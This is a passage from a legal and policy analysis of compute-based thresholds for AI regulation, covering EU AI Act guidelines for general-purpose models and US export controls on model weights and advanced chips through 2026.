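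The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a customer takes a model trained with 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to modify it. The total of 1.04 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the customer has used less than a third of the original compute and so does not normally become a provider. The original developer would have crossed the threshold by doing the same work itself. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the customer as a provider if the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks.

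In a later FAQ, the AI Office tied a company's responsibility to how much it modifies a model and how much control it has over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Control matters when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service without receiving the weights, because the original provider may then be responsible for the modification.

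### The open-source exemption

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about either.

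To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission also requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence cannot allow only non-commercial use or require separate permission once a product has a certain number of users. The provider cannot charge for access, or offer the model only on its own website and show advertisements there. It can ask for credit, sell optional support and include proportionate licence restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

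Systemic-risk models lose the exemption. If the company in the worked example released its model under a qualifying licence, it would have only the two remaining basic duties at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but all the basic duties and the systemic-risk duties at 1.04 × 10^25. The counting rules therefore affect open-source developers near the threshold more than their closed-weight competitors, who have to write the documentation at either count.

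### What legal weight the guidelines have

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may count compute differently and defend its method if the Commission disagrees. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own interpretation, and few providers will want to risk a fine to dispute a point about discarded data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The Office can use such requests to ask for the calculation behind a compute figure.

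The Commission cannot freely depart from its own guidelines either. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes such rules. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. A provider that followed the published counting rules would have a strong defence against a fine, even if a court later preferred another interpretation.

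The guidelines also affect how easily a provider can rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission says it will ask whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that does not appear in the AI Act. A provider whose arguments are rejected could challenge this test in court. The Commission also rejects the argument that a company's safeguards remove the systemic risk, since the duties exist to make companies maintain such safeguards. But it confirms that the bar for high-impact capabilities will rise as the best models improve, which helps providers of older models.

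### How quickly the Commission can change them

The Commission opened its consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the final guidelines 87 days later. In that time it raised the general-purpose threshold tenfold and rewrote the rule for modified models. But a pool of 15 outside experts had been working on these questions since September 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. A delegated act would take about four months to two years, and Parliament or the Council could block it. Neither can block guidelines, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them whenever experience, new technology or a court judgment makes that necessary.

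The European Commission does not appear to have published a revision of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) by December 2026. In May 2026, the guidelines' web page offered only the original version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines. These look like mistakes, because the update describes the 2025 rules and still gives the threshold as 10^23.

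The Commission can freely change the 10^23 figure and the one-third rule through guidelines, since it created both. It has less freedom over what counts towards 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 names the main activities to count, so leaving any of them out entirely would be hard to defend. Smaller changes would usually matter only for models near the threshold. For example, if the Commission stopped counting discarded data, the total in the worked example would fall by only 17%. Counting the parent model's training compute towards a distilled model's total would have a much larger effect, because a small model trained on Grok 4's answers would go from far below 10^25 FLOP to about 50 times the threshold.

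## The legal authority of BIS to widen or narrow its rules

BIS can change the scope of its export rules much faster than the Commission can amend the European threshold. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the President broad power over exports and exempted most uses of it from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. But the power covers only transfers to foreign countries and foreign persons. In 2024, BIS relied on a different statute to seek information about large models that never leave the United States.

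### What the Commerce Department can control

The Act (U.S. Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019) applies to goods, software and technology. Technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and BIS classified model weights as technology. Any transmission out of the United States is an export. The Act also covers shipments between two foreign countries and transfers to a new user within a foreign country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, so a company in California that gives controlled weights to an engineer on a temporary work visa has exported them.

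The Secretary of Commerce exercises this power for the President, through BIS, and must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Their departments also help approve the criteria for adding items to the control list or removing them, and they take part in licensing decisions. The Act gives none of them a veto over a rule change. If they disagree with Commerce, the outcome depends mostly on the White House.

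Congress also set out ten policies for using this power. The government should control exports only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary to protect national security or further foreign policy. It must keep checking that the controls do not damage American leadership in science and industry, and should update them regularly.

The Act also states that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item. This is a reason to raise a threshold for model weights over time. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, a law-firm article from July 2026, reports that US government evaluators put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier and found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap stays that short, a foreign buyer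 who cannot get an American model's weights could download something similar within a year.

Officials may use the Act only to further all ten policies together. Read literally, this requirement is nearly impossible to meet, because the policies include both withholding technology from rivals and keeping American companies competitive abroad. Companies can rarely sue BIS for neglecting a policy, so the policies matter mainly in arguments within the government and with Congress.

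### Five ways to change the scope

The table lists BIS's main instruments, from the broadest to the narrowest.

| Instrument | To widen the rules | To narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | Add an entry or lower its threshold | Delete an entry or raise its threshold |
| Rules on foreign-made items | Cover items made abroad with US technology or equipment | Limit the rule to fewer items or destinations |
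| Licence exceptions | Withdraw an exception | Create one |
| Licensing policy by country | Require licences for more countries, or presume refusal | Require them for fewer, or review each case on its merits |
| Letter to one company | Require a licence for named items | Withdraw the letter or exempt some recipients |

A change to the control list affects every exporter of the item at once. BIS could have raised the threshold for model weights from 10^26 to 10^27 operations by notifying two committees of Congress and then replacing one figure in ECCN 4E091.

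The list mostly applies to items that come from the United States or contain more than a small share of American content. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that BIS can also control a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment. BIS used this method for model weights in January 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule covers weights produced abroad if the facility that produced them, or a major component of it, is controlled US computing equipment. Suppose a company in Singapore had trained a closed-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in its own data centre. It would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil, even if nobody in the United States had worked on the model. Without this provision, developers could have avoided the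 control by training abroad.

Licence exceptions let exporters ship without applying for a licence if they meet certain conditions. The January 2025 rule included one for small shipments of chips to most countries. It allowed each buyer up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year, according to a White House estimate cited by Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS deleted this exception in November 2026, along with the worldwide chip licence requirement that had made it necessary. The new rule restricts supplies to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, with an exception for data centres that provide it only for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

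BIS also decides which countries exporters need a licence to ship to, and how readily to grant one. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the about 40 countries for which advanced chips already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The standard for reviewing applications can matter as much as the list of countries, because a presumption of refusal is close to a ban, while case-by-case review leaves the result open. In January 2026 BIS adopted case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China, subject to nine conditions.

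BIS's narrowest instrument is an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company that it needs a licence. The Act expressly allows this kind of individual notice. In April 2025 BIS used a private letter to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chips bound for China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. Mondaq found that the only public record of the letter was Nvidia's report to investors. Sales resumed in July, and the government published no document about that change either.

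### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two named AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Deliberate violations of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

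The government then narrowed the control in a second letter, which exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether.

The letter applied regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. Like a designation under the AI Act, it covered individual models, but Commerce did not have to hear from the company first or publish its reasons. This makes letters the quickest way to cover a model that a threshold has missed. But when a letter is unpublished, other developers cannot learn from it which features of a model would lead to the same treatment.

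The legal basis for Lutnick's letter was doubtful. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out, one of the regulations he cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas his letter covered all foreign persons. The letter also identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Its coverage of online use was another difficulty, because online customers receive a model's answers but not its weights. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court appears to have ruled on these points.

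### Why BIS can act so quickly

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite and consider comments, and then usually wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly all BIS actions under the Act from these requirements. The exemption remains unchanged in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024).

BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The January 2025 rule was an interim final rule, although BIS gave exporters four months before most of the new licence requirements applied. The November 2026 rule, which removed ECCN 4E091 among many other changes, took effect three days after BIS released it on 16 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS may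 revise the rule afterwards, but companies must follow it in the meantime.

The government can still take a long time to agree on a rule. In May 2025, BIS promised to replace the framework it had issued that January. It sent a draft for White House review in February 2026, withdrew it in March, and published a rule only in November. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of the disagreement between departments over whether to issue the rule at all. The replacement came 18 months after BIS promised it, well within the range for a European delegated act.

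### A slower process for emerging technologies

The Act has a separate process for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already controlled under certain other rules. An interagency group must first identify them, using public and classified information. It must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread. The process must include a period for public comment.

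Once the group has identified a technology, Commerce must control it, at least by requiring licences for exports to countries under a US embargo. The State Department must also propose the control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If the international group has not adopted the control after three years, the US government may decide whether to keep its own.

BIS has little reason to use this process when it can amend the control list under its general powers. But the process would suit a lasting rule on model weights, because the group would have to consider whether foreign models make the control pointless. Public commenters might also point out a badly chosen threshold before it took effect.

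Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited this part of the Act, which permits "interim controls", including individual notices, on technology that the interagency process has identified. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government could argue that an earlier review had covered AI, since BIS included it in a broad list of candidate technologies in 2018. That list is a weak basis for controlling two models by name. The general power to send individual notices would have been a safer basis, although it still requires Commerce to consult other departments.

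### Published weights and free speech

BIS's regulations do not cover technology and software published without restrictions on further distribution, so most open-weight models fall outside them. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion. That would be a bold argument, because customers could use Anthropic's models but not download them.

BIS wrote the exclusion itself and could try to repeal it. But the Act also protects material that the President may not restrict under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an older sanctions law. That material includes publications, films and other "informational materials", with exceptions for some controlled technology. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify.

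The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a stronger obstacle. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption source code online. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing system an unlawful restraint on publication. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before the court ruled again. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

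Programmers read source code to understand how a program works, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. The government would therefore argue that it is controlling a working tool, not the expression of an idea. Researchers could reply that they study published weights and share modified versions to communicate their results. This reply is strongest against a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights, and much weaker against a control on private transfers of closed weights, which is what BIS chose in 2025.

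### What courts and Congress can do

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This has weakened most federal agencies, but it affects BIS less because the Court based its decision on the general law on judicial review of agencies, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that law.

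Companies can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or gone entirely beyond its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reserved it for cases where an agency does something a statute specifically forbids. A company can also break the rule and contest the penalty, but few would take that risk.

A compute threshold would probably survive even a full review, because the Act clearly leaves the contents of the control list to the Secretary. The November 2026 rule is more vulnerable because it extends to data centres that rent out computing power. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that this service was not subject to export rules, since the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the customer. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given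 it the power to regulate such services. Congress did not pass the bill, and opponents of the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that BIS lacks that power.

Congress can overrule BIS by passing a new law. It can also cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each house under the Congressional Review Act. The Export Control Reform Act does not exempt BIS rules from this procedure. The President can veto either measure, so overturning a rule the President supports would take a two-thirds vote in each house. In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own.

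Agencies must submit their rules to Congress so that it can use this power. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that BIS should have submitted its 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq. BIS must also notify two committees before it amends its regulations, but this requirement does not cover letters to individual companies.

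### Transfers abroad and safety at home

Export law mostly does not cover what a company does inside the United States. A developer can train a model with 10^27 operations, run it on servers in Virginia and sell access to American customers without BIS's approval. Export law does not require the developer to test the model first. If an American criminal then uses the model to attack an American hospital, export law does not apply because nothing has been exported.

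However, the government can use export licences as leverage over safety. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models. This leverage works best on companies with many foreign customers or employees, because a company that served only Americans and employed no foreign persons could ignore the threat of export controls.

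### The 2024 reporting proposal

BIS tried to close part of this gap with a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required developers of very large models to report to BIS even if they never exported anything. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure that industry can supply the national defence and lets it demand information for studies of industrial capacity.

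President Biden had ordered the reports in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and directed Commerce to update the technical conditions as needed, so Commerce could change the threshold without a new order or law.

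The proposal would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last large run, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

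The proposal also covered owners of large computing clusters, defined as groups of connected machines capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips have that capacity, and at 40% utilisation they would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. BIS would therefore have known about most machines that could train a covered model in a month or less. BIS had already begun to adjust the order's conditions by proposing to count only clusters with network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second, up from 100 in the order.

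BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, and that answering its questions would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected more companies to reach the thresholds as AI developed and planned to respond by raising them, noting that updating the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time".

The proposed duties were lighter than a licence requirement or the EU's systemic-risk duties. Companies would have had to report their test results, but not to carry out particular tests or fix any problems they found. Heim and Koessler thought the order's requirements largely fit their idea of using compute as a first filter.

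BIS had a less secure legal basis for collecting this information than for controlling exports. The Defense Production Act concerns industrial readiness, so BIS had to explain why the defence industry needed the information. It argued that arms makers would build these models into their products and that the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. That argument is stronger for questions about models that might guide drones than for questions about models that might mislead voters. BIS also had to allow time for public comment, because its exemption from that requirement under the Export Control Reform Act did not apply.

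President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposed reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports and the duty to keep the threshold up to date. It did not affect the January 2025 control on model weights, which relied on the Export Control Reform Act.

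BIS's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act came from an older order from 2012, so it did not depend on the later order. BIS had already used this power in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies that it thought were developing such models. A later administration could therefore order a similar survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing this part of the Act. As of December 2026, BIS does not appear to have revived the proposal, so it would have no regular reports from developers to show how many models a new compute threshold would cover.

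## The 2025 control on model weights and its withdrawal

BIS has used its export powers to regulate AI models by training compute only once, in ECCN 4E091. It published the entry on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and removed it on 19 November 2026 without enforcing it. Unlike the European threshold, the American one was paired with a comparison to open-weight models, so closed-weight models were automatically released from control as open-weight models improved.

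### Which weights the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of a closed-weight model once its training had taken 10^26 operations. Because BIS counted later training as well as pre-training, a company could take its own model over the threshold after release. If it pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used another 3 × 10^25 to train it further, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would have brought the weights under the control.

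Under the counting rule for synthetic data, a small difference in the share of such data could determine whether a model is covered. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to generate unpublished examples with one older model. If those examples make up 11% of the training data, the company has to count the operations used to generate them, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and puts the model above the threshold. If they make up 9%, the company leaves those operations out and the model stays below it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would count those operations in both cases.

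Modified copies of controlled weights needed a licence too. For weights produced abroad, the rule text in AGORA includes any that were further trained, fine-tuned or quantised. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper machines, usually with a small loss of quality. Without this provision, a company might have argued that a compressed copy was a new product that had not been trained with 10^26 operations.

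The control on weights produced abroad applied to every destination, but a developer could have avoided it by training entirely on chips outside US export control. This gap was minor in early 2025 because almost everyone who could afford such a training run used American chips.

### The exception for American and allied companies

BIS's exception for weights let companies based in the United States or one of the 18 listed allies and partners, including their foreign subsidiaries, transfer weights without applying for a licence. The recipient had to be outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It also had to store the weights in a facility that complied with three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres.

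A Californian company could therefore have sent its own model weights to its subsidiary's data centre in Brazil without a licence, if the building was secure enough. It would have needed a licence to send them to an independent Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused one. The same exception let companies send advanced chips only to recipients inside the listed countries. BIS was more lenient with weights, presumably because a company that sells online access to its models needs copies near its customers.

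The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set 15 January 2026 as the compliance date for the three paragraphs containing the security requirement, eight months later than for the rest of the rule. BIS required chip exporters who used the exception to obtain a certificate from the buyer and file it, but required nothing similar for weights, so it would have learned little from the exception about how many models had crossed 10^26 operations or who owned them.

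BIS used the definition in ECCN 4E091 in two other places. Allied companies that received chips under the exception had to promise not to rent them out, without BIS's permission, to train models that met the definition for companies from outside the listed countries. BIS also added a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must look into, for cloud providers anywhere that helped a company from outside those countries train such a model. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would also have loosened these restrictions on computing power.

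### The comparison with open-weight models

A closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations was still exempt from the control if it was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. This was because refusing a licence for it would serve no purpose if anyone could download a better model.

The table shows four hypothetical closed models. At first, the best open-weight model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 55 on a combined test, so the comparison exempts none of the four. Then another developer publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and scores 68.

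| Closed model | Training compute | Test score | Free if "powerful" means compute? | Free if it means test score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 70 | Yes | No |
| C | 4 × 10^26 | 66 | No | Yes |
| D | 5 × 10^26 | 78 | No | No |

Either way, two of the four models stop being controlled on the day of the release, and BIS does not have to publish anything. The developer of the open-weight model need not be American, so a Chinese company could have lifted US export controls on several American models by publishing a better open-weight model.

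This works like a frontier-relative threshold, except that it follows the best open-weight model instead of the largest training run. It is easier to administer because outsiders can download and test an open-weight model, but often cannot estimate the compute used to train the largest closed model.

The comparison would also have made most of the controls temporary. If open-weight models stay six to eight months behind closed ones, as leading Chinese models were in 2026, the entry would stop covering a typical closed model within a year of its release. The controls would only have delayed the spread of each model's abilities, though that delay may still be valuable if defenders use the time.

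But the mechanism could only remove models above 10^26 operations from the control. To cover a model that matched them with less compute through better training methods, BIS would have had to lower the threshold by a new rule. If open-weight developers had stopped publishing their best work, the open-weight models used for comparison would have stayed the same while more closed models passed 10^26.

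A single overall comparison can also remove controls from the wrong model. Suppose model A in the table is weaker overall than the new open-weight model but much better at designing proteins. Lifting the controls on model A would then give foreign buyers something they could not download. Comparing models on each dangerous ability would avoid this, but it would require many more tests and lead to many more disputes.

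### Who decides which model is more powerful

Under US export rules, exporters normally classify their own products. They can ask BIS for a formal classification but usually don't have to, and they are liable if they classify a product incorrectly. The companies that wanted to export models B and C would therefore have made the first judgment on them.

Training compute would be the simpler measure, and it fits an entry that already uses a count of operations. The exporter knows how much compute its own model used and needs only the figure for the open-weight model, which anyone can estimate if the developer has published the number of weights and training tokens. But model C used more compute than the open-weight model and is still worse, so controlling it would deny foreign buyers a model inferior to one they can get for free.

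Test scores are closer to what BIS cared about, but they depend on which tests are used and how long the models may reason before answering. The owner of model B, which is two points ahead, would have a strong reason to look for a test on which it is behind. BIS could have prevented most such disputes by naming the open-weight model to beat and the tests to use, and updating both every few months. But BIS would then have been deciding the rule's scope itself, and the threshold would no longer really have adjusted automatically.

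BIS never had to settle such a case. The largest open-weight model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a comparison based on compute alone could not yet have exempted any model above the 10^26 threshold.

For other changes, BIS would have needed to amend the rule. It had called compute a proxy and promised to consider better measures, and the rule's preamble cited Congress's wish that export rules have "the flexibility to be adapted". BIS invited comments until 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying, so any new threshold based on those comments would have come after companies had adapted to the old one.

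### How BIS changed its chip thresholds

BIS has limited chips for longer, and has rewritten those limits several times since 2022. It mostly uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 5,000. An H100's is about 15,800.

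| Date | Main numerical change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for China if a chip reaches 4,800 on a similar performance measure and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the data-exchange test; licence at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 TPP if the performance is packed into a small enough area; a less strict regime for some weaker chips |
| December 2024 | A new limit for high-bandwidth memory, based on bandwidth per square millimetre |
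| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips going to data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China and certain other countries |

The first rule failed because Nvidia could design around it. The company sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same processing speed but with data exchange slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, BIS released new limits that covered the A800. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor* reports that BIS corrected and clarified those limits in March 2024. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, and BIS eventually stopped that chip with a private letter.

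A developer could have stayed under the threshold for models in the same way, by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Developers would have had less reason to do this, because less compute usually makes a weaker model, whereas the A800 lost little that mattered to many buyers. BIS would also have found it harder to notice, because a developer of closed-weight models can keep its training compute secret, while a chip's TPP is on its data sheet.

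The January 2026 change may be the best guide to how BIS would have treated an outdated model threshold. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) kept the licence requirement for chips such as Nvidia's H200 but replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. BIS could instead have let Nvidia sell the H200 by raising the limit of 4,800 TPP, which is about a third of the chip's performance. Exporters still had to apply, so BIS continued to receive information from them and kept its leverage. By analogy, BIS might have left the model threshold at 10^26 operations and approved more applications.

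### The announcement of May 2025

When Commerce announced the end of the whole AI Diffusion Framework, Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the instruction not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule". BIS planned to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register soon.

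These complaints were mostly about the framework's restrictions on chips, which sorted countries into tiers and affected far more companies than the control on weights did. In May 2025, Grok-3 was the only model that outsiders knew to be clearly above 10^26 operations. BIS did not claim that the dangers that it had used to justify ECCN 4E091 had passed. Four months earlier, it had cited warnings from the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

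The withdrawal surprised some experienced observers. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (January 2025) advised companies to prepare for the new rules because the concerns behind them would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". The firm was right about access to computing power, which BIS took up again in November 2026, but wrong about model weights.

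BIS's first plan for the formal notice was narrower than the announcement. BIS said in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it would rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a more streamlined rule for deploying American AI abroad, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It is unclear whether those portions included the weights control. BIS withdrew its draft in March 2026.

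### Eighteen months as an unenforced rule

The regulations therefore still required a licence to export controlled weights until November 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether Congress should have received the 2025 announcement. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only started rescinding the framework, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was complete. Commerce wrote in one version of its press release that it had "announced" the rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" it.

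GAO treated the planned rescission and the decision not to enforce the framework as separate acts. It agreed with Commerce that the rescission was unfinished, so there was nothing yet to submit to Congress. But it considered the non-enforcement decision final, because BIS had told its staff not to enforce the framework against anyone and had set no further step that might change this. GAO therefore concluded that the instruction to staff was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

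Commerce argued that it was only choosing how to use its enforcement staff. GAO had accepted a similar argument in 2024, when the Department of Education gave student borrowers a year without the usual penalties for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, but exporters of model weights no longer had to do anything in practice. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

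GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, and the Congressional Review Act leaves little room for lawsuits over a failure to submit a rule to Congress. GAO's decision mainly gave Congress an argument for voting on the non-enforcement policy. Congress does not appear to have overturned the policy. Even if it had, President Trump could have vetoed the resolution, and BIS could still have declined to bring individual cases.

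Exporters faced some risk because the rule remained in force even though it was not being enforced. A company that sent controlled weights to an independent buyer in India in 2025 broke the rule, and the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could in theory pursue the violation. A court would probably protect a company that had relied on such a clear public statement, but a cautious lawyer would have preferred a formal repeal.

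BIS's treatment of rented computing power gives this worry some basis. Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. Many companies thought this allowed data centres in Malaysia or Singapore to rent chips to Chinese customers. BIS now maintains that the requirement always covered some of these arrangements, such as those where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose this themselves.

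### The formal repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally contained both the formal notice and the replacement that BIS had promised. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. It removes the control on weights (ECCN 4E091), the provision on weights produced abroad, and the exception for American and allied companies. BIS's summary explains at length why it restricted remote computing but gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, saying only that the rule formalises the 2025 rescission.

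The replacement is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and it requires exporters to investigate the customers of the data centres they supply. BIS had promised a "much simpler rule". The replacement does not control model weights and returns to restricting the means of producing them.

The new limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore far below what a Chinese company would need to train a leading model in a reasonable time. A company could try to combine capacity from several data centres, but BIS counts linked data centres together.

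A limit on computing power slows down Chinese companies that want to train their own models, but it does not stop an American company from selling a finished model's weights to a buyer in a country where BIS would have refused a licence under the old entry. American developers rarely want to sell their best weights outright, so losing the control on weights may have little practical effect for now. Losing the security condition in the old exception may matter more, because it would have applied whenever a company stored its own weights abroad.

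The delay also had disadvantages. The framework's conditions on chips and its red flag for cloud providers would have made it harder for Chinese companies to train models above 10^26 operations in other countries. After giving up these restrictions, BIS took 18 months to issue new ones on data centres that rent to such companies. National Law Review describes how data centres for these customers grew in Southeast Asia while BIS had no clear rule against renting to them.

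Commerce restricted models once in 2026, but it relied on provisions other than ECCN 4E091. That entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would not have suited his purpose well, because it covered transfers of weights and he wanted to stop foreign persons from using the models at all. Enforcing it would also have been awkward, because his own department had called the rule ill-conceived. As of December 2026, BIS does not appear to have proposed any new compute threshold for model weights.

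### Reducing the scope to nothing

BIS's power to adjust the scope of its rules thus included the power to remove the control entirely. Congress did not vote on the control when BIS introduced it, stopped enforcing it or deleted it. BIS needed a regulation to introduce the control and another to delete it, but only a press release and an instruction to staff to stop enforcing it for the 18 months before the deletion.

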